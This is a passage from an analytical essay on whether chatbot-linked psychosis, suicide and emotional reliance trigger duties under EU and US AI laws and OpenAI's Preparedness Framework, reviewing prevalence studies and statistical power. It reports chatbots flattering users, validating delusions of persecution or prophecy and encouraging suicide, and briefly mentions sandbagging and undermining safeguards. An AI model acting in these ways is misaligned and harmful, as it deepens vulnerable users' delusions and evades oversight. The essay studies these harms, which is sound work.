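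Under the Code, a developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, starting with a list of risks that its model might pose to public health and the other interests named in the Act. The Code gives public mental health as one example. The developer then analyses each risk on the list and fully assesses only those it decides are systemic. A full assessment includes tests, estimates of likelihood and severity, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

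A developer that never considered mental health would therefore struggle to show that it had followed the Code. But a developer could consider it and conclude that the risk is not systemic. Its best argument would be that the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities, since a small, outdated model can also flatter a user or go along with a delusion. However, newer models can remember personal details and sustain long, convincing conversations, which may be why people confide in them. The number of users is another reason to treat the risk as systemic.

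The EU therefore appears to require developers to consider psychological injury, but to assess it fully only if they classify it as a systemic risk. Developers make that classification first, though the Commission's AI Office can challenge it. OpenAI's compliance document covers only the four risks that the Code makes mandatory.

The EU's incident rules are much broader than California's. A "serious incident" includes one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. Under the Code, a developer that knows or reasonably suspects that its model caused a death must report it to the AI Office within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline for serious harm to mental or physical health is 15 days.

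### California's chatbot laws

Two weeks after SB 53, California enacted *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition probably includes general chatbots like ChatGPT, since they have many other uses.

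An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol, which has to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These duties protect adults as well as children. They resemble a release gate, but they require a procedure rather than a particular test result.

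From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals they issued and describes their protocols. The report may include "only the information listed", so it will not give the number of deaths, or even the number of different people referred. Referrals could rise because more users were in crisis, because the chatbot had more users, or because the company had become better at detecting crises.

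Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If an operator followed the law and a user died anyway, the family would have no claim under this statute, though they might have one under ordinary liability law.

California went further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill's authors say they named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 "after coaching by ChatGPT". From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The assessment must cover harms including physical harm and "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological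 or emotional harm to a reasonable child".

This is the closest any of these American laws comes to making psychological injury a factor in release decisions. An update counts as substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. A change that made a chatbot much more flattering might qualify, even though it would probably not require testing under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The operator must take reasonable measures against any risk it finds. From 2029, if an assessment shows that a substantial update increases the risk to children, the operator will also need an independent audit before release.

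But the law sets no level of risk at which the operator must withhold the chatbot. An earlier bill, AB 1064, would have come closer. It would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025.

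A company could also argue that the "reasonable child" standard does not require it to assess psychological harm that a typical child would not suffer, even if a child who is already developing psychosis might. The standard does not apply to physical harm, so suicide and self-injury do not raise the same problem.

Adam's Law also regulates how chatbots behave towards children. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or reliance on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or using excessive praise or flattery. Unless a parent changes the settings, children can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. An operator that does not determine users' ages must apply most of these protections to everyone, so some adults may benefit too.

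An earlier version of the bill prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to increase engagement, and treated it as excessive when it was likely to undermine the user's autonomy or judgement. The final wording on praise and flattery is easier to understand but misses cases where a chatbot validates a harmful belief without praising the user, such as calmly agreeing with a child that his teachers are plotting against him.

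Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and their parents can sue for actual harm if the operator breaks the rules on crisis response, default settings or chatbot behaviour. Only prosecutors can take action under this law over a missing risk assessment.

The move from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a short gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's requirements for break reminders and protection from sexual material for users known to be minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the replacement rules do.

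### Other states and Congress

Utah, New York and Maine were among the other states that regulated chatbots in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. New York's law on companion chatbots, which is separate from the RAISE Act, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind them that they are not talking to a person. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Utah regulates chatbots that offer mental health support, mainly through disclosure and privacy rules, while Maine's law applies to businesses that let customers mistake a chatbot for a human.

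U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for offering chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual conduct with minors. Its strongest protections, like those in Adam's Law, would end at 18, although adults can also develop delusions or become suicidal.

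### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, does not need a law specific to chatbots to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and how they make money from user engagement. It used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

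The FTC's more recent inquiry is an investigation of possible violations. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas in October and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) then reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC also wanted testimony. "Safety incidents" could mean many things besides injuries to users, so the subpoenas do not show that psychological harm is the FTC's main concern.

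The FTC's legal test suits diffuse harm better than the disaster laws do. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In its *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980), the agency wrote that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", so it can add up separate injuries. Under the same statement, purely emotional harm is a poor basis for a case, though risks to health and safety can qualify. A case about suicide or psychosis would therefore be easier to bring than one about loneliness.

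State attorneys general can use similar consumer laws, and some have sued AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which 42 attorneys general told developers that sycophantic and delusional outputs are "dark patterns". The term refers to designs that undermine people's ability to make their own choices.

### Would a hundred suicides trigger a legal duty?

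Suppose a hundred adults take their own lives over a year, each after separate conversations in which the same chatbot encouraged them. The company later learns of every death and suspects that the chatbot contributed. All the frontier laws are in force, the company's model is large enough to fall under them, and each law applies to these users.

| Law | Do the deaths trigger a new duty? | Reason |
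|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | There are enough deaths, but no single incident and no listed pathway |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | It has the same definition |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for each death | The company must report to the AI Office within ten days |
| California's SB 243 | No | The suicide protocol must already exist, and the yearly report leaves out deaths |
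| California's Adam's Law | No | Its duties after a death apply only to children |
| FTC Act | No | The agency can investigate, but the company does not have to come forward |

If thieves stole the weights of the model in the example and their copy encouraged one person to die by suicide, the company might have to report that death under SB 53 because it resulted from the theft, but it would not have to report a hundred deaths involving the official version.

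If the users were children, Adam's Law would require the company to notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The company would not have to tell the state. The duty applies when an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". That phrase could mean that the conversations led to the death or self-harm, or that the operator learned of it from them. The second reading would make little sense for most deaths, since a child who has died cannot tell the chatbot about it.

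The example also assumes that the company knows about the deaths, though it would usually see only that someone had stopped using the chatbot, unless a relative, lawyer or journalist told it more. The EU's reporting duty depends on the company knowing about a death, so even in Europe the AI Office might receive only a few of the hundred reports.

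## How many users are harmed, and how much of the harm do chatbots cause?

A company seldom learns that a user has died, but it can search its conversation logs for signs of distress. OpenAI did this and reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

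ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages come to 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two groups. OpenAI says some users fall into more than one group but doesn't say how many, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

These figures also cover only one week. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people each week, to 29 million, if they were always different people. The weekly figure alone is not enough to narrow that range.

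ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. At the rates OpenAI reported in October 2025, about 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania, but the rates may well have changed. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its methods and users would change. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for *The Observer*, still relied on those figures in April 2026.

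### How reliable are the companies' counts?

Rare conditions are hard to count because even a very accurate detector can flag more unaffected people than affected ones. Suppose 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, it will raise about 800,000 false alarms, and only about 41% of the people it flags will be real cases.

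OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. But it does not give its detector's error rate, or say whether 0.07% is the share of users the detector flagged or an estimate corrected for errors. If it is the uncorrected share, a false-alarm rate of 0.07% could account for the whole figure with no real cases. The figure could also be too low, because people with delusions usually don't realise they have them, and a calm, articulate message about a secret mission may not look like an emergency.

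Outsiders cannot settle this. A member of OpenAI's council on wellbeing told reporters that its members do not know how the company reached the figure for psychosis and mania, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, as saying that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

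Anthropic has published a more detailed count for Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements and take actions that went against their values. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude had told users that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, or that they were prophets. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

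The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, because someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to tell the chatbot. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and 48,000 with signs of actual distortion.

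These figures count conversations, not delusional people, and one person can have many conversations. The "severe" rating also covers cases where the chatbot made up information, which can mislead someone who is well. When the researchers checked the classifier against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a person might have rated some of the "severe" conversations "moderate".

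The study is more useful for understanding how the distortion happens. Claude mostly validated what users already believed and less often invented falsehoods, and users tended to seek this validation and build on it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. Training on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

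### How common is psychosis without chatbots?

Many people with a psychotic illness use chatbots, so a conversation can contain signs of illness without having caused any injury.

The best available base rate comes from *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019), which combined studies from around the world and estimated that 26.6 adults in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. All the studies predate ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so it could not have affected the estimate. But rates varied greatly from place to place, and the average may not fit ChatGPT's users, who have a different mix of ages and countries.

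Jongsma and colleagues' yearly rate of 26.6 per 100,000 is about 0.5 per 100,000 each week. OpenAI's 0.07% is 70 per 100,000 each week, more than 130 times higher, but the two figures measure different things. Jongsma and colleagues counted people who became ill for the first time, while OpenAI counted anyone who showed possible signs that week, including people who had been ill for decades. OpenAI also included mania and an unknown number of false alarms. For a fair comparison, someone would have to run the same detector on similar people's emails and diaries.

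Surveys give much higher figures still. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, using a recruitment website. Of the 846 who had used AI chatbots, 107 (almost 13%) agreed that AI communicated things to them that only they could understand. A similar number thought AI interacted with them in a special way because of who they were.

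It is very unlikely that one young chatbot user in eight is psychotic. Some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot that remembers their preferences and private jokes. Another questionnaire item was that AI systems use people's data to influence world events, which many well-informed people believe. The survey suggests that chatbot experiences resembling delusions are fairly common among young adults, but it cannot show how many of them are ill. Estimates of "AI psychosis" can range from under 0.1% to over 10%, depending on what the researcher counts.

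### Do chatbots make people ill, or do ill people seek out chatbots?

The leading account of how a chatbot could worsen a delusion is a feedback loop, which *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other.

The loop might begin when a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues seem to be whispering about him. Because its training rewarded agreement, the chatbot says his concern makes sense. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and becomes more certain. His next message is more suspicious, and since the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next reply is more suspicious too. He may also spend less time with friends who would tell him he was wrong. A person prone to psychosis is at greater risk, partly because people with psychosis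 tend to become certain on very little evidence.

Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this idea by simulating 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from encouraging paranoia to asking open questions. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This is evidence that the model can adopt and reinforce a user's suspicions. It is weak evidence about people, because a model playing a paranoid user may be much easier or much harder to sway than a real person.

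The reverse explanation is that unwell people seek out chatbots, for example when they feel frightened or alone at night. Buck and Maheux found that young adults with more symptoms of psychosis risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it more intensively. In the higher-risk group, 22% used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The higher-risk group was about twice as likely to regard it as a therapist (46% against 22%).

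Illness may lead people to chatbots, and chatbots may then make it worse. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which lonely people turned to AI companions and continued use then deepened their isolation. If both happen with illness, a survey taken on a single day will show only that illness and chatbot use go together.

Some cases must also be coincidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 24% of American adults in one national survey said they had used chatbots for mental health. If that is right, roughly a quarter of adults who become psychotic would have used chatbots this way even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis. The share is probably higher, since unwell people have more reason to look for help. Relatives could then find long, strange conversations on these people's phones even if the chatbot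 had played no part in the psychosis.

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that delusions have also incorporated each new technology in turn. Patients believed they were receiving secret messages from the radio, then from television, then from the internet. On this view, many cases of AI psychosis are ordinary psychosis with a modern theme. But the commentary accepts that a fluent, responsive system raises the risk. Unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot can change its output in response to a user's delusion, which is the main reason to take the feedback loop seriously.

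### What do psychiatric records show?

Psychiatric records are better evidence than news reports, because a clinician has examined the patient. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots (Aarhus University, *New research*). They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed their mental health. Eleven of these cases involved delusions and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also found 32 patients whom chatbot use might have helped, for example by teaching them about symptoms or easing loneliness.

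Nobody had systematically asked these patients about chatbots, so the count includes only those whose clinicians happened to mention chatbots in their notes. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls it the tip of the iceberg. He also says the study does not prove causation. The number of such notes rose over time, but so did chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of chatbots.

A similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee covered December 2022 to April 2026. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports on 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of talking to a chatbot, so the historical point about radio and television applies well to them.

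Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among the other patients. Chatbots may push some people into a first episode, or people in the early stages of an illness, who do not yet have a diagnosis or a doctor, may be the most likely to talk it over with a chatbot. In 18 of the 28 cases, raters judged that the AI had mainly amplified ideas the patient already had. Most of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this timing with that model's sycophancy. But chatbots were also becoming much more popular, so cases would probably have increased even if GPT-4o had been no more sycophantic than earlier models.

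Individual cases point to a similar mixture of causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional during intense chatbot use (UCSF, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). The lack of a history does not rule out a hidden vulnerability. John Torous, a psychiatrist interviewed in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025), doubts that chatbots cause psychosis in people with no other risk factors, but adds that people may not know they have any.

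Collections of self-reported cases can be larger, but they come only from people who already think a chatbot harmed someone. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use (2026)* analysed 185 such reports. Of these, 102 involved delusions, and the chatbot had validated the belief in about half of those. About a third of all the reports mentioned a previous mental illness, but the rest may include people whose illness was not mentioned or never diagnosed.

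All this makes it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's delusions. Nobody has shown how often they do, or whether they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the published cases cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse.

### What have experiments found?

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so those who were already unwell should be spread evenly between the groups. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran one of the largest trials of AI companionship, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one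 version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warmer versions increased attachment. On scales of 0 to 100, their users scored 6 points higher for sadness when a conversation ended, 10 points higher for feeling understood, and about 3 points higher for relying on the AI. Users also found the warmer versions more engaging, by 11 points at first but by 4 points in the twentieth session. People were enjoying the chatbot less while becoming more attached to it, a pattern researchers also see in some addictions. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their emotional or social health.

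This is good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment, but it doesn't show harmful emotional reliance, because a user can feel a few points of sadness at the end of a chat without neglecting friends or duties.

In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)*, people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among the 183 participants, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)*.

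Longer studies have found more signs of harm, but they did not use random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. Only 439 of the 1,182 users completed the second survey, though the researchers tried to correct for the dropout. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and Aledavood, 2025) studied the social media posts of people who used AI companions and found more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. It also found more open expression of grief, which could be healthy, and some of the users interviewed valued the emotional support.

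Heavy use raises the same difficulty. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated people. To test whether heavy use causes these problems, researchers would have to assign some people to talk to a chatbot for hours a day, possibly for months. That would be hard to justify if they expected it to harm the participants.

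Trials of this size can detect changes in average mood, but they are almost useless for studying psychosis. At the base rate, the expected number of new psychotic disorders among the 2,000 people in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues would be about 0.04 over the four weeks. If the chatbot made psychosis ten times as likely, the expected number would still be 0.4, and most such trials would have no cases.

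### Can a chatbot change beliefs without the user noticing?

Some people worry that chatbots gradually change what ordinary users believe. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot the researchers had built. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

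Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, these shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert version had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage suitable conversations, 40% of that group never saw basic income mentioned.

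This is reassuring about hidden political influence, but much less so about delusions. A person who thinks his neighbours are spying on him will raise the subject himself, perhaps for hours every night. The 21-point shift suggests that chatbots can strongly influence people when the conversation is about the relevant subject, though an opinion about government payments is much easier to change than a person's sense of what is real.

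### Do chatbots also prevent harm?

Estimates of the harm chatbots do should also account for the people they help. The best evidence of such benefits comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In a 2025 randomised trial, it significantly reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list, according to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are not getting treatment. The result also may not apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI, which are not designed as therapy.

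There is less evidence that chatbots prevent self-harm. Kirk and colleagues mention research linking AI companions to a reduction in suicidal thoughts. Some users say a chatbot talked them out of suicide. They may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. The same problem applies when a family believes a chatbot caused a death.

Prevented deaths are even harder to find than deaths a chatbot may have caused. A family can find a disturbing conversation on a dead person's phone, but someone who felt better after talking to a chatbot leaves no death for a coroner or journalist to investigate. Lawsuits and news reports will therefore tend to miss the benefits. Companies have the opposite bias because they gain from publicising the people their chatbots helped. Studies so far have not established whether the net effect on suicide is harmful or beneficial.

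### Looking for excess cases among 900 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, slightly more than ChatGPT had in late 2025 but fewer than it has now. About 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so roughly 240,000 of these users would do so even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised that rate by 1%, it would cause about 2,400 additional cases a year. That is a lot of people, but their cases would be very hard to distinguish from the other 240,000.

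Imagine an ideal experiment in which one group uses the chatbot and another, chosen at random, does not. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. For rare events, the number of person-years needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × (r₀ + r₁) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

where r₀ is the yearly rate of new cases without the chatbot, r₁ is the rate with it, and 7.85 comes from the two chances the researchers chose. One person followed for a year contributes one person-year. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving the effect makes the study about four times as large.

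| Increase in risk | Excess cases a year among 900 million users | Person-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,400 | 590 million |
| 10% | 24,000 | 6.2 million |
| 50% | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| 100% | 240,000 | 89,000 |

The first figure is so large because chance can hide a small effect. A group of 590 million people would have about 157,000 new cases in a year. A 1% increase would add about 1,570 cases, but the difference between two such groups would typically vary by about 560 from chance alone. A smaller study could easily miss the increase. Even if a company randomly divided all 900 million users into two groups and followed them for a year, the experiment would be too small to detect it reliably.

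A 1% fall would be just as hard to detect, so the company could not prove that its chatbot was preventing about 2,400 cases of psychosis a year. The absence of a visible increase in psychosis therefore does not show that chatbots are harmless. A few dozen tragic cases are also not enough to establish that the overall rate has risen.

Without an experiment, researchers would have to compare the number of cases with the number they expected, and the expected number is uncertain. Jongsma and colleagues give a margin of error for their average of 22.0 to 31.7 cases per 100,000. For 900 million users, that is 198,000 to 285,000 expected cases, a range of 87,000, which is about 36 times the 2,400 excess cases.

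Large effects should be easier to find. The Danish region in the records study has about 1.4 million inhabitants. At the average rate, about 370 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year. If half of them used chatbots and this raised their risk by 50%, there would be about 90 more cases a year, well beyond the normal variation of about 20. A 1% increase in risk would add only about two cases, too few to distinguish from that variation. Researchers could detect the larger increase with a good national health register, but they would still have to rule out other causes, such as changes in drug use or in how doctors diagnose psychosis.

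A small average effect can also result from a large effect on a small group. Suppose a chatbot doubled the risk for 1% of its users and did nothing to anyone else. If those nine million people started with an ordinary risk, there would again be about 2,400 excess cases, and the overall rate would rise by 1%. But researchers who could identify the vulnerable users and study only them would need about 89,000 person-years in each group instead of 590 million. If these users already had an above-average risk, the study could be smaller still.

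It would be wrong to expose vulnerable people to a chatbot to see whether it made them psychotic. A company could run a more ethical study by testing a safeguard that it expected to help. It could introduce the safeguard for some users a few months before others and compare how many in each group became ill. The company would need users' consent and access to their medical records, because a detector that scans conversations cannot establish who has developed a disorder.

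Researchers at UCSF and Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison may show whether the delusions or the heavy chatbot use came first, and how the chatbot responded as the patient became ill. It cannot show how common AI psychosis is among all users, because everyone in the study is already a patient.

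## Can harm spread over millions of people count as a catastrophe?

A danger has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a Tracked Category. OpenAI's framework does not assess psychological injury against these criteria, but they are specific enough for others to try. Suicide and psychosis come much closer to qualifying than emotional reliance or the slow loss of judgement.

### Is there a causal pathway?

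OpenAI first requires a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for delusions, in which a user's existing vulnerabilities and heavy use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and tendency to make things up, contributing to delusional thinking. This is close to the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues simulated.

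Olisaeloka and colleagues call their mechanism provisional, and *The Parallel Consultation* treats such mechanisms as hypotheses that the case reports suggest but cannot confirm. However, OpenAI asks only whether someone can identify a pathway. It also writes in its framework that a company may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized", and its biology category rests on threat models rather than a record of attacks. By that standard, the evidence on psychosis is fairly good, because it includes reports of real patients.

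A more serious objection is that Tracked Categories are capabilities, and a chatbot needs no special ability to agree with a deluded user. A weak model might even do it more often. But two of OpenAI's Research Categories, deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, cover a model's "ability and propensity" rather than ability alone. Recent models can also remember a user and keep up a convincing conversation for weeks, which older software could not do. Psychosis therefore seems to meet the first criterion, though it fits awkwardly in a framework built around what models can do.

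Measurability is a harder requirement to meet. Testers can count how often a model endorses a delusion, but OpenAI also wants the score to "closely track" the potential for severe harm. Testers would have to show that fewer people fall ill when a model scores well on delusions, which is much more difficult.

### How small an effect would injure thousands?

The Preparedness Framework sets its bar for severity at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, which need not come from one event. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators gives the example of more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". A few thousand unconnected suicides could meet the framework's bar but would not match the document's example.

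Some of OpenAI's thresholds already cover the combined harm from separate events. The High threshold in biology is about the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, and the one for hacking is partly about the volume of existing cyberattacks. A thousand extra ransomware attacks, each on a different company, would also be a diffuse harm.

The earlier example of a chatbot with 900 million users shows how small an effect would be enough. About 240,000 of those users would develop a psychotic disorder in a year anyway. For suicide, suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users would take their own lives anyway, which makes 90,000 deaths a year. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the chatbot would have to raise the rates by these amounts:

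| Injury | Cases a year without the chatbot | Rise needed over a year | Rise needed over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New psychotic disorder | 240,000 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Suicide | 90,000 | 2.2% | 4.4% |

The six-month column matters because OpenAI decides on releases one model at a time, and a model may have a successor within months. A harm that takes ten years and five models to reach 2,000 cases would be hard to blame on any one release.

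These percentages make the severity criterion look easy to meet, but they create a problem for anyone who wants to widen the frameworks. A 1% rise in psychosis is too small for any realistic study to detect. If an effect that small is enough, almost any product with a billion users might qualify as a catastrophic risk, and neither the company nor its critics could prove whether it did.

Researchers have documented dozens of cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Vanderbilt study, reports 28 cases among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. Clinicians will have missed others, but the claim that thousands of people have been gravely injured is still an extrapolation. But OpenAI requires only a plausible threat model of severe harm, and an effect of a few percent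 on a billion users is plausible.

OpenAI does not define "grave injury". A psychotic disorder that puts someone in hospital or ends a career surely counts. A person who has drifted away from friends has lost something important, but few doctors would call that a grave injury, however many people it happened to. OpenAI's alternative threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is also hard to meet. If each case cost $100,000, it would take two million cases to reach $200 billion.

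### Can an old illness be a new risk?

The "net new" criterion covers only outcomes that people could not bring about with the tools of about 2021. Psychosis and suicide long predate those tools, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* traces delusions about the technology of the day back more than a century. In the Vanderbilt study, Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases.

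Yet OpenAI does not require the injury itself to be new. Its High threshold in biology covers help with known threats. Anthrax is an old disease, but a novice's ability to make a weapon from it would be new. Under OpenAI's wording, an outcome can also be new in its scale or its cost. Someone could argue in the same way that a shared delusion used to require another person with the time and willingness to share it, whereas now hundreds of millions of people can talk at any hour, for almost nothing, to a system that may go along with whatever they believe.

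This argument has a problem, because any outcome becomes new if it is described narrowly enough. "Psychosis" existed in 2021, while "psychosis after three weeks of conversation with a language model" hardly could have, so the choice of description can't settle whether the outcome is net new. A more useful test is whether as many people would have fallen ill with only the tools of 2021, which is again the question about excess cases. If chatbots have merely replaced radio and television as the subject of delusions, there are no excess cases and nothing is net new, but if they make thousands more people ill, the outcome is new in scale. An old illness can therefore qualify if there is good reason to think that it has become more common.

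### Can anyone undo the harm?

OpenAI's last criterion is that severe harms are felt immediately, or are inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy them. Death cannot be remedied. Psychosis is treatable, though treatment may not restore a lost marriage or job.

A company can change its chatbot for every user within days, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Such changes can work. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

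The answer depends on whether "the outcome" means one death or the whole toll. The whole toll is the more natural reading, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of casualties. On that reading, psychological injury does not meet the criterion, because separate injuries build up over months and a company that noticed the first fifty could prevent most of the rest.

A reasonable reply is that a company can only fix a problem it knows about. If the increase is too small to show up in health statistics, the chatbot may go on injuring people for years, even though the company could stop it in an afternoon. One could argue that a remedy is not "feasible" when nobody knows it is needed, though that stretches the wording. Still, OpenAI is not very strict about this criterion, since it justified tracking AI self-improvement by calling the risk only "potentially irremediable".

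### Does a catastrophe have to be a single event?

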